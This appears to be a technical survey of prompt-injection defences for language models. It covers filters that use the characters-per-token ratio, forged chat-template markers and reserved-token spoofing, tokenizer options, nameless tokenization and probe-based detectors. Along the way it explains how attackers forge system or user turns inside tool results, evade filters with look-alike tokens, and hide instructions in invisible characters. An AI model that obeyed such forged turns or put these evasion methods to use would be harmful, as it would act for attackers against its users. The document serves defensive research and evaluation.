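GPT-2's tokenizer needs six tokens for 你好吗 ("How are you?"), which has three characters. Most of those tokens are fragments of a character's bytes. Decoding a fragment separately still produces at least one character, usually a meaningless placeholder, so the decoded pieces add up to six characters or more. For English, the pieces add up to exactly the length of the original. The test is therefore:

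script ratio = total length of the separately decoded tokens / length of the prompt

A result of 1 means the main filter can be used, and a higher result indicates a script such as Chinese or Arabic. Zychlinski and Kainan didn't test encoded text in those scripts, because they knew of no firm evidence that such attacks work.

An emoji or an invisible character can also raise the result above 1, since GPT-2 usually builds each from several bytes. Exempting every prompt with a result above 1 would therefore exempt English messages that contain an emoji. Measuring the script ratio separately for each passage would limit the problem.

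The second tokenizer also helps little with languages written in the Latin alphabet. An older OpenAI tokenizer splits the Polish word "szczęście" (luck) into four tokens, or 2.25 characters each. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (Erdogan, Gorle and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's tokenizers also split Turkish moderately more than a multilingual tokenizer does. For Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, the older ones used several times as many tokens per character as the multilingual one. GPT-4o's tokenizer came much closer to it, so using a newer tokenizer should be fairer to speakers of these languages. JFrog's thresholds still come entirely from English prompts.

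### When attacks are rare

The JFrog data contained about five encoded prompts for every plain one, but in real traffic ordinary prompts vastly outnumber encoded attacks. To see how much this matters, suppose a filter misses 0.4% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless prompts, and 100,000 prompts arrive.

| Attacks among 100,000 prompts | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
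|---|---|---|---|
| 83,333 (five in six, as in the JFrog data) | 83,000 | 67 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 (one in 100) | 996 | 396 | 72% |
| 100 (one in 1,000) | About 100 | 400 | 20% |
| 10 (one in 10,000) | About 10 | 400 | 2% |

At one attack per 1,000 prompts, a filter that is right 99.6% of the time raises four false alarms for every real one.

Judging by Zychlinski and Kainan's accuracy figures, the real false positive rate, which they don't state, was probably higher than 0.4% for most of the tokenizers. For any one tokenizer, accuracy was identical on four of the five encodings, most likely because the filter caught practically every prompt in those encodings and made all its errors on the plain prompts, which were the same each time. Plain prompts made up half of each comparison, so an overall error rate of 0.4% with GPT-4o's tokenizer would mean that the filter wrongly flagged about 0.8% of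 them. The same reasoning gives 0.4% for Llama 3.2 and 1.2% for Gemma 3. At one attack per 1,000 prompts, precision would be about 11% with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 8% with Gemma 3's.

Other kinds of detector have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes one that gave an attacked agent a higher score than an unattacked one in 88% of comparisons. Its calculated precision at one attack per 1,000 is only 0.4%. Precision also depended on how difficult the harmless cases were. With the attack rate fixed at 2%, it was 11.7% for ordinary harmless cases and 3.9% for ones chosen to be difficult.

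JFrog's harmless prompts were probably not very difficult. About 60% came from two collections, one about the video game Dota 2 and the other about Science On a Sphere, a globe display used in museums. Neither is representative of what people paste into a chatbot at work.

### Hashes, web addresses, code and pasted data

*Rare Not Random*, a post by the maintainer of a tool that searches code for leaked passwords and access keys, shows that random-looking strings can have low ratios. A 24-character key took 22 tokens, or 1.1 characters per token. A string of 15 letters and digits resembling part of a hash, the fingerprint software uses to identify a file, took ten tokens, or 1.5 characters per token. Both ratios are far below JFrog's thresholds.

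This sensitivity is useful for finding leaked keys. Among strings that other rules had already picked out as possible secrets, a threshold of 2.5 characters per token found 98.6% of the real ones with a precision of 57.3%. Entropy, an older measure of randomness, found 70.4% with a precision of 21.1%. In a prompt filter, the sensitivity is a drawback because it can flag a programmer who only wants help with a log file full of hashes.

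Roberts and colleagues measured characters per token for eight kinds of text with ten tokenizers. For most tokenizers, the ratio was almost ten times as high for essays and code as for emoji. Together with the results for keys and hashes, this suggests how a filter would treat harmless material:

| Pasted text | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary source code | Passes with a recent tokenizer |
| A list of hashes or access keys | Flagged |
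| One hash in a long message | Passes the whole-prompt test, but a sliding window flags it |
| A web address made of readable words | Usually passes |
| A web address with a long tracking code | A sliding window flags the code |
| Columns of numbers | Depends on the tokenizer |
| A row of emoji | Flagged |

Source code is less of a problem than it might seem, but Roberts and colleagues used Python code from a well-known library, which has readable names and regular formatting. Code that a program has compressed by shortening every name could score lower. Erdogan and colleagues found that OpenAI's two newer tokenizers handled code much more efficiently than its older ones, so a filter that uses an older tokenizer would probably flag more programmers. For numbers, characters per token differed by a factor of two between the most and least efficient tokenizers, enough to move a spreadsheet across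 a threshold.

Exceptions can reduce these false alarms. In *Rare Not Random*, ignoring strings that contained common English words cut false positives from 7,894 to 2,508 but raised the number of missed secrets by 308. A prompt filter could ignore strings with the exact length and format of a standard hash, but it shouldn't ignore every hexadecimal string, because hexadecimal can also encode a message.

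### Decoding what the filter finds

Encoding is not evidence of bad intent. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes safety filters for AI agents, pairs risky requests with harmless ones that look similar. One harmless request asks the model to decode a Base64 message that says "Hello World". In the risky version, the encoded message is an instruction to ignore the model's earlier instructions. Both encoded strings would have a low ratio, and only decoding them reveals the difference.

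Some filters decode the text instead of measuring the ratio. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines one for agents that connect to outside tools. The filter decodes Base64, hexadecimal and five other formats, then compares several versions of the text with 93 patterns typical of attacks. It can tell the two Base64 messages apart, but only if the developer anticipated the encoding and the instruction resembles a known pattern.

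The two methods work well together because the ratio can pick out text in an unfamiliar cipher, which a list of decoders would miss, and decoding can clear most of the harmless messages that the ratio flags. Text that no decoder can read could go to a slower check. Blocking every low-ratio prompt makes sense only where users have no reason to send encoded text, such as on a restaurant's booking page. Even there, the filter would need an exception for emoji.

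### Attacks that don't change the ratio

A malicious request written in fluent prose has an ordinary ratio of characters to tokens. Pratap and colleagues didn't measure this ratio, but the role-play jailbreaks they collected use normal sentences, which tokenizers handle efficiently. Damianakis and Psounis place ciphers and encodings in one of six classes of prompt injection. Other classes include impersonating a trusted source and giving the model a false reason to comply. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) assembled a collection of injections to test detectors, and only 9% were in the encoded category, which included look-alike letters. That figure reflects how the researchers built the collection, not how often attackers use encoding, but a filter that caught every encoded injection would still miss most of the rest.

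The ratio does have one advantage over detectors that learn from examples of attacks, which can mistake harmless questions about security for attacks. Shire and Kim found that a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 in the usual test wrongly flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public sources. A question about how prompt injection works contains many of the same words as an attack, but it is still plain English, so a characters-per-token filter should let it through.

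Machine-made suffixes may also escape detection. The search that creates them picks tokens directly from the vocabulary, including long ones, so a suffix can be nonsense and still have many characters per token. JFrog didn't test any of these suffixes.

None of its five encodings used invisible characters either. Of the 130 invisible characters that Li, Eichler and colleagues tested for marking documents, 106 added three or four tokens each in GPT-4o's tokenizer, so a passage made entirely of such characters would have a very low ratio. In a longer text, though, they might not lower the average enough to be detected. Suppose an email has 2,000 visible characters at 4.79 per token, and an attacker adds an instruction of 70 invisible characters that take four tokens each. The email then has 2,070 characters and about 698 tokens, a ratio of 2.97, so it passes. Checking the ratio in a sliding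 window should catch the instruction, but searching for the invisible code points is simpler and won't flag a hash.

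## Forged chat markers

An attacker can copy the markers that separate the turns of a conversation. The tokenizer may encode a copied marker as one reserved token or as several ordinary ones, and this can determine whether the model follows instructions placed after it.

### How a chat template marks turns

A chat model receives the whole conversation as a single sequence of tokens. The chat template marks where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. Qwen's *Key Concepts* describes a format in which each turn consists of a start marker, a role name such as "user", a line break, the message and an end marker. After the last message, the template opens a turn for the assistant, and the model writes its reply there. Other companies use different markers, and agents also need markers for tool calls and their results.

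The start and end markers are reserved tokens, but the role name is an ordinary word. As Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, a model could always identify the writer of a message by finding the last reserved start marker before it and reading the role name that follows. This method is reliable only if the template alone can put reserved tokens in the sequence.

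### One marker, two versions

Most tokenizers don't meet that condition by default. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The marker that opens the assistant's turn has two possible encodings:

| | As a reserved token | As ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Token ids | 32001 | 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989, 29958 |
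| What the ids stand for | The whole marker | A less-than sign, a bar, "ass", "istant", a bar, a greater-than sign |
| Number of tokens | 1 | 6 |
| Text after decoding | 13 characters | The same 13 characters |

A tokenizer normally looks for reserved strings before it splits the rest of the text, so it converts those 13 characters to 32001 wherever they occur. This lets developers write out a whole conversation as text and tokenize it in one step. But if a stranger's email contains the same characters, the model receives a real turn marker in the middle of the email. Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and a careless program runs them.

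The two versions look identical in a log because logs usually store text, not token ids, and both versions have the same characters before tokenization and after decoding. A hidden character leaves an extra code point for an investigator to find, but a forged marker has the same bytes in both versions, so only a record of the token ids would show which one the model received.

Qwen's *tokenization note* gives the example of a line of code that prints the end-of-document marker. The line takes eight tokens if the tokenizer treats the marker as ordinary text, but four if it recognises the marker and uses the reserved id 151643. The note calls the eight-token version correct and says that Qwen's tokenizer used to produce it by default.

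Converting typed text to reserved tokens can also crash a server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) describes a fault in vLLM, a program for running open models. When a text-only prompt spelled out the markers that stand for an image or video, vLLM looked for the missing data and stopped with an error.

### What the reserved token adds

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) raised the average success rate of injections on AgentDojo from 5.18% to 32.05% by wrapping them in chat templates, but its main comparison changed both the text and the token ids. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) changed only the ids and kept the text the same.

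The study used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent reads a tool result that contains an injection. The attack succeeds if the agent then calls a tool that the attacker named. The forged markers closed the tool result, opened a system turn containing the attacker's instruction, and reopened a user turn.

Splitting these markers into ordinary tokens adds 7 to 33 tokens to the prompt, and the extra length alone might affect the model. A control version therefore kept the reserved tokens but split ordinary words in the tool result until the prompt was equally long. The extra tokens changed the success rate by at most 1.7 percentage points. The table compares this control with the split markers and with an injection that used plain role labels instead of markers.

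| Model | Aim of the injection | Reserved tokens, same length | Markers split | Plain role labels | Drop from splitting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful action | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Data theft | 99.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Harmful action | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data theft | 92.7% | 27.2% | 8.0% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS 36B | Harmful action | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |
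| Seed-OSS 36B | Data theft | 78.6% | 39.3% | 57.8% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Harmful action | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | Data theft | 90.0% | 89.5% | 41.6% | 0.5 |

On the first three models, the reserved tokens account for most of the attack's success, with drops of 39 to 66 points. On Llama and Seed-OSS, plain role labels worked better than split markers. On Qwen3 8B, however, split markers still worked far better than plain labels, so the text of the markers must have caused most of the effect.

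Qwen3 8B writes out its reasoning before it acts, and this seems to help the attacker by making the model more likely to take a forged turn as real from the text alone. Turning the reasoning off cut the success of split markers in the harmful-action test from 75.3% to 35.8%, while reserved markers worked slightly better than before. The gap between the two grew from 8 points to 50. Much of the fall came from replies that called no tool, which rose from 25% to 64% in a repeat of the comparison.

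Deng and colleagues had earlier found that splitting markers had almost no effect on Qwen3 8B. The probability that the model gave to the attacker's tool fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues reproduced that change on their own data, even though the same kind of splitting cut the attack success rate by 54 percentage points. The earlier experiment left little room for a difference to show because it used only cases where the probability was already close to 100% and measured it after forcing the model to start a tool call.

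Zhan and colleagues tested what gives a reserved token its effect by keeping one token at each marker's position and replacing only its embedding. On Llama, the success rate stayed at 96.1% with the embedding of another reserved token and was 98.4% with that of the closest ordinary token. It was only 58.4% with the average embedding of the marker's six or more text pieces. The attack therefore doesn't depend on one particular token id, and an ordinary token with a similar embedding can replace the reserved one.

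Training seems to create this effect. Unlike under-trained tokens, reserved markers appear at every turn of the conversations used to teach a model to chat. Zhan and colleagues compared three instruction-trained models with their base versions. The instruction-trained models always responded more strongly to reserved markers than to split ones, and the base models never did.

The difference was smaller in complete tasks. On AgentDojo, where an attack counts as successful only if the agent achieves the attacker's goal, splitting the markers reduced attack success by 10.3 points on Qwen3 8B and 6.8 on Qwen3 32B.

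### The safety option and the markers it misses

The usual way to split forged markers is the `split_special_tokens` option, which the Hugging Face Transformers library added in August 2023. With the option on, the tokenizer is supposed to treat marker strings in a message as ordinary text.

Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, tested the tokenizers of 256 open models. They started with the 400 most-downloaded text models in a public collection and kept those that had a chat template and loaded without custom code. With default settings, all 256 let text in a user's message produce a reserved token. With the option on, 56.6% still did.

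| Developer | Tokenizers tested | Still forgeable with the option on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7% |
| NVIDIA | 11 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 50.0% |
| AllenAI | 4 | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0% |
| Meta, Google and OpenAI | 16 | 0% |
| Others | 132 | 50.8% |

The option affects only tokens that the developer has labelled "special" in the tokenizer's settings. Many developers label the markers for turns but not those for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. A forum answer, *How to understand the special tokens?*, explains that all of them are just ids to the model, and that the label controls how other software treats them. Developers may leave the label off because that software usually hides special tokens when it displays a reply, whereas an agent must detect a tool-call marker to run the tool.

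The missed markers are a particular problem for agents because they surround tool results, which can contain text from strangers. Zhan and colleagues found the same gap in a separate survey of 400 chat models, where the option missed tool or reasoning markers in 255. They also built attacks using only these markers. Splitting the markers lowered the attacks' success rate by 9 to 20 points on the four models they tested. Even without splitting, the success rate was 18 to 51 points lower than that of a forged system turn.

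Yang and colleagues found that in 99.6% of the tokenizers, a marker typed in a message still became a reserved token when it went through the library's function for filling in chat templates. Willison had suggested that developers use this function and expected it to handle the problem, though he wanted confirmation.

### Giving the markers no name

Yang and colleagues propose a way of building prompts in which no text can produce a reserved token. They call it nameless tokenization because the reserved tokens keep their ids but no longer have a string that stands for them. It works like this:

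1. Make a copy of the tokenizer and empty the table that turns marker strings into reserved ids. The copy splits ordinary text exactly as before, but can only treat a marker as ordinary text.
2. Fill in the chat template with a placeholder where each message will go.
3. Find the markers in the result. They must all come from the template, because it doesn't contain any messages yet. Replace each one with its reserved id.
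4. Put the messages in place of the placeholders, and use the copied tokenizer to encode everything between the reserved ids.
5. Send the model the finished sequence of ids instead of text, so that no later program can tokenize it again.

The method doesn't need a list of possible attacks. Yang and colleagues tested 16,415 marker strings altered with changes such as different capitals, added spaces and hidden characters. By default, 27.3% produced a reserved token, compared with 5.1% with the safety option on and none with the new method. Prompts without attacks produced the same tokens as before, so the change shouldn't affect ordinary use.

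Zhan and colleagues designed a similar encoder that individually excludes the ids of five Kimi-K2 tool markers. Those ids are part of the main vocabulary, so emptying the separate table would not be enough to block the markers. Zhan and colleagues also warn against the shortcut of sending text straight to the part of the tokenizer that merges bytes. This drops spaces at the start of a text and loses emoji altogether, but it works on plain English markers, so a developer might not notice the fault.

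Mistral's *Control Tokens* describes a design with the same aim. The company's first tokenizer encoded instruction markers as ordinary text, so a user could type them. Later versions insert the markers' token ids directly, and Mistral says users can never inject the markers because they don't exist as strings. That protection depends on which software prepares the prompt. When Yang and colleagues tested Ministral 3 with a standard tokenizer, typed markers became reserved tokens.

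### When the reserved token matters

Splitting the markers had much less effect in Yang and colleagues' main test than in Zhan and colleagues'. Yang and colleagues gave five open models 296 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a review was positive, and included in each user message an instruction to reply with a fixed code. The attacks differed only in the text before and after this instruction.

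| How the attack introduced the instruction | Success with a standard tokenizer | Success with nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled look-alike markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Forged system turn | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

Removing the reserved tokens reduced the success rate of a forged user turn by only 7 points, and misspelled markers worked just as well as correctly spelled ones without reserved ids. Almost all of the drop came from Ministral 3 8B, where the success rate fell from 100% to 67.2%. On the other four models, it fell by two points or less.

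Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, which makes it possible to see where the difference comes from.

| Test on Llama 3.1 8B | Success with reserved tokens | Success with split markers |
|---|---|---|
| In a user message, with no warning (Yang and colleagues) | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| In a user message, with a warning in the system message (Yang and colleagues) | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| In a tool result, asking for a harmful action (Zhan and colleagues) | 98.2% | 39.7% |

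The warning, added to the system message as a defense, told the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it. Without it, the model had little reason to reject an instruction in a user message. Anything resembling a new turn was enough to make an injection work, so the reserved token could add almost nothing. With the warning, an injection with no markers worked only 4.1% of the time, but a forged turn with reserved tokens still worked almost every time.

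In Zhan and colleagues' test, the instruction was in a tool result, and developers train models to give tool results less authority than user messages. The reserved token seems to matter most when the model would otherwise give the surrounding text less authority, because the token makes that text appear to have ended. The comparison is rough, since the two studies used different tasks and requests. The forged role probably doesn't explain the difference, because Zhan and colleagues got similar results on Llama when they forged a user turn instead of a system turn.

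The defensive message had very different effects on the five models:

| Model, with the defensive message | No marker | Look-alike markers | Forged user turn, reserved tokens | Forged user turn, split markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 2.0% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1% | 54.1% | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0% | 23.0% | 99.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 65.2% | 36.1% | 45.9% | 41.2% |
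| GPT-OSS 20B | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

Splitting the markers helped Llama and Ministral most. Gemma hardly needed the extra protection, and GPT-OSS followed the injected instruction whatever the developer did. Splitting also helped Qwen3.8 when the attacker forged a tool result, cutting the attack's success rate from 53.4% to 0.7%. The usual safety option misses some markers, including Qwen3.8's tool markers.

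Yang and colleagues also tested a model trained with separate embeddings for instructions and data. Almost none of the attacks worked on it, with or without nameless tokenization. However, its accuracy on ordinary tasks was 74.7%, compared with 86.1% for a version trained without the separation.

### Fake markers and the leading models

A developer who uses a closed model through an online service usually sends text and has no control over the tokenizer. Even if the company prevents that text from being encoded as reserved tokens, text that looks like a chat marker can still deceive the model. Edelman and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo's office tasks, using fake markers that tokenizers would encode as ordinary text. They also measured how often a model carried out the same requests when the real user made them, because it might refuse some requests no matter who made them.

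| Model | Obeyed the real user | Obeyed the forged user turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed the forged turn about as often as they obeyed the real user. In a second test with harmless requests, such as forwarding an email or adding a meeting to a calendar, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. The researchers let the attacker insert any characters into a tool result, but real tools sometimes alter or remove characters, so success rates in practice could be lower.

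These results are compatible with Zhan and colleagues' finding that splitting markers helps. The fake turns in Edelman and colleagues' tests combined two kinds of evidence about who was speaking, text that looked like a turn boundary and a request written the way users write. Edelman and colleagues separated the two by asking models whether a passage in a conversation had come from a tool. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong when only the writing style was misleading, but fake markers around random text often misled it. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes over misleading style than over fake markers.

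Training a model to resist either misleading style or fake chat markers may leave it vulnerable to the other. When Qwen3.5 27B was trained to ignore misleading style and then tested on fake markers, its accuracy was at most 36.2% on any set of markers and did not improve at all on Qwen's own. Training it on fake markers did not help it with style either.

### Searching for marker strings

A filter can search untrusted text for the exact markers of every well-known chat template. This is quick and will catch direct copies, but it misses misspelled markers, which may work almost as well. In Yang and colleagues' test without the warning, misspelled markers worked 93.0% of the time, compared with 99.9% for exact ones.

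Exact matching is more useful if the prompt also contains a warning. Blocking the reserved markers would then force an attacker to use something weaker. For example, misspelled markers succeeded 54.1% of the time on Llama and 23.0% on Ministral, where exact markers had worked almost every time. But those misspellings were not chosen to be as effective as possible. Zhan and colleagues measured what happens when an attacker knows that the tokenizer will split exact markers and tries many alternatives:

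| Model | No defence | Markers split, best of six simple misspellings | Markers split, best of more than 100 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |

On the first three models, the best alternative replaced each marker with an ordinary token that had a similar embedding. *MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) had already used this substitution to evade filters that delete reserved tokens. The replacement on Llama looked nothing like a chat template, so neither searching for misspellings as well nor converting look-alike characters to a standard form would catch it.

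Filtering individual characters also misses forged markers that don't use those characters. Many developers build prompts with Handlebars, a program that inserts data into a text template. By default, it replaces angle brackets with harmless codes, a precaution meant for web pages. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) found that this broke every marker made with angle brackets but left role labels with colons and Markdown headings unchanged. On GPT-4o mini, the replacement reduced the success rate of attacks with Llama 3's markers from 56% to 12%. Attacks with a role name and a colon succeeded every time, with or without the replacement. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted almost all the attacks in both cases.

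An exact match can also be a false positive, because people who write about language models need to mention these markers. *Disallowed special token found*, by krzysztop, describes how Sourcegraph's coding assistant rejected a collection of files for learning about language models because they contained a start-of-turn marker. A reply on the company's forum said that the rejection was a deliberate guard against prompt injection.

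A marker is more suspicious in a recipe or restaurant booking, which has no obvious reason to contain one, than in a programming manual, which may contain dozens. None of these studies measured how often markers appear in real messages, so the precision of a search for them is unknown. Zhan and colleagues did run their encoder, which changes only text containing markers, on 562 harmless tool results from two benchmarks, and it left every one unchanged. However, those results covered subjects such as banking and travel, where markers would be rare anyway.

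### The cost of deleting markers

A filter that finds a marker can delete it, replace it with a placeholder, or swap its characters for similar-looking ones. Yang and colleagues compared these methods with nameless tokenization, which changes only the text's encoding. To see how much each method damaged legitimate text, they wrote 200 questions about passages that contained markers. The model had to copy the passage, give the first marker, count the markers, or rewrite the passage with the markers blacked out.

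| Treatment of markers in a message | Correct answers about the markers | Success of a forged user turn | Success of a forged system turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 99.9% | 46.9% |
| Delete them | 2.2% | 74.6% | 64.5% |
| Replace them with a placeholder | 23.0% | 77.8% | 61.8% |
| Swap in look-alike characters | 24.1% | 94.7% | 59.7% |
| Nameless tokenization | 59.9% | 92.8% | 68.0% |

The attack figures come from the test without the warning. With no treatment, models did badly partly because copying a marker meant producing the reserved token that ends a reply. Deleting the markers made the answers worse because the model could no longer see what the question was about. A developer asking for help with a chat template would have the same problem. Nameless tokenization preserved the markers as text and gave by far the best answers, although the models still got about 40% wrong.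 The questions were artificial, so the scores measure how badly a filter can damage such text but not how often users would notice.

Deletion did work better against a forged user turn. It cut the attack's success rate to 74.6%, compared with 92.8% for nameless tokenization, because it removed the text that looked like a turn boundary as well as the reserved token.

Against a forged system turn, however, every treatment raised the attack's average success rate. This is probably because, without reserved tokens, the injected instruction became part of the user's real message, where a model with no warning is more likely to obey it. With the tokens, the instruction was in a separate system turn, followed by an empty user turn. Deleting the markers raised the success rate from 8.8% to 56.1% on Gemma and from 25.7% to 68.2% on Llama, but barely changed it on Qwen3.8 and GPT-OSS, where almost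 every attempt had already worked.

Nameless tokenization raised the average further, to 68.0%, so preventing forgery can make a particular attack more effective. The defensive message might have prevented this increase, but Yang and colleagues don't report results for combining it with forged system turns. Flagging an incoming message before changing it would at least preserve evidence of the attempted forgery.

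### Checking what the model believes

The system that builds the prompt has a record of where each message came from, so a detector can compare the true source with the one the model seems to assign. Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had written each part of a tool result. The answers reliably showed which forgeries had worked, but this method required a lot of extra computation. It also failed when the injected text included instructions on how to answer. In that case, Gemma 4 31B identified almost none of the forgeries, and Qwen3.5 27B only a quarter.

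They had more success with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal numbers at each token. They trained it to predict whether the token came from a tool. The detector raises an alarm if the probe classifies part of a tool result as coming from somewhere else. The training conversations contained random tokens and no attacks, so the probe had to learn from the structure of the turns rather than typical attack wording.

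The probe separated clean tool results from forged ones almost perfectly, with a false positive rate below 1%. It did better than probes trained on examples of injections, and it caught the forgeries that contained instructions on how the model should answer. The test counted only injections that had worked at least once in eight attempts, which is reasonable for a detector meant to find forgeries that deceive the model.

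A linear probe needs access to the model's internal numbers, so a company that uses a closed model through an online service can't add one itself. The probe also detects only text that the model attributes to the wrong source. A model can correctly identify an injected instruction as part of a web page and still follow it, and the probe would not flag this.
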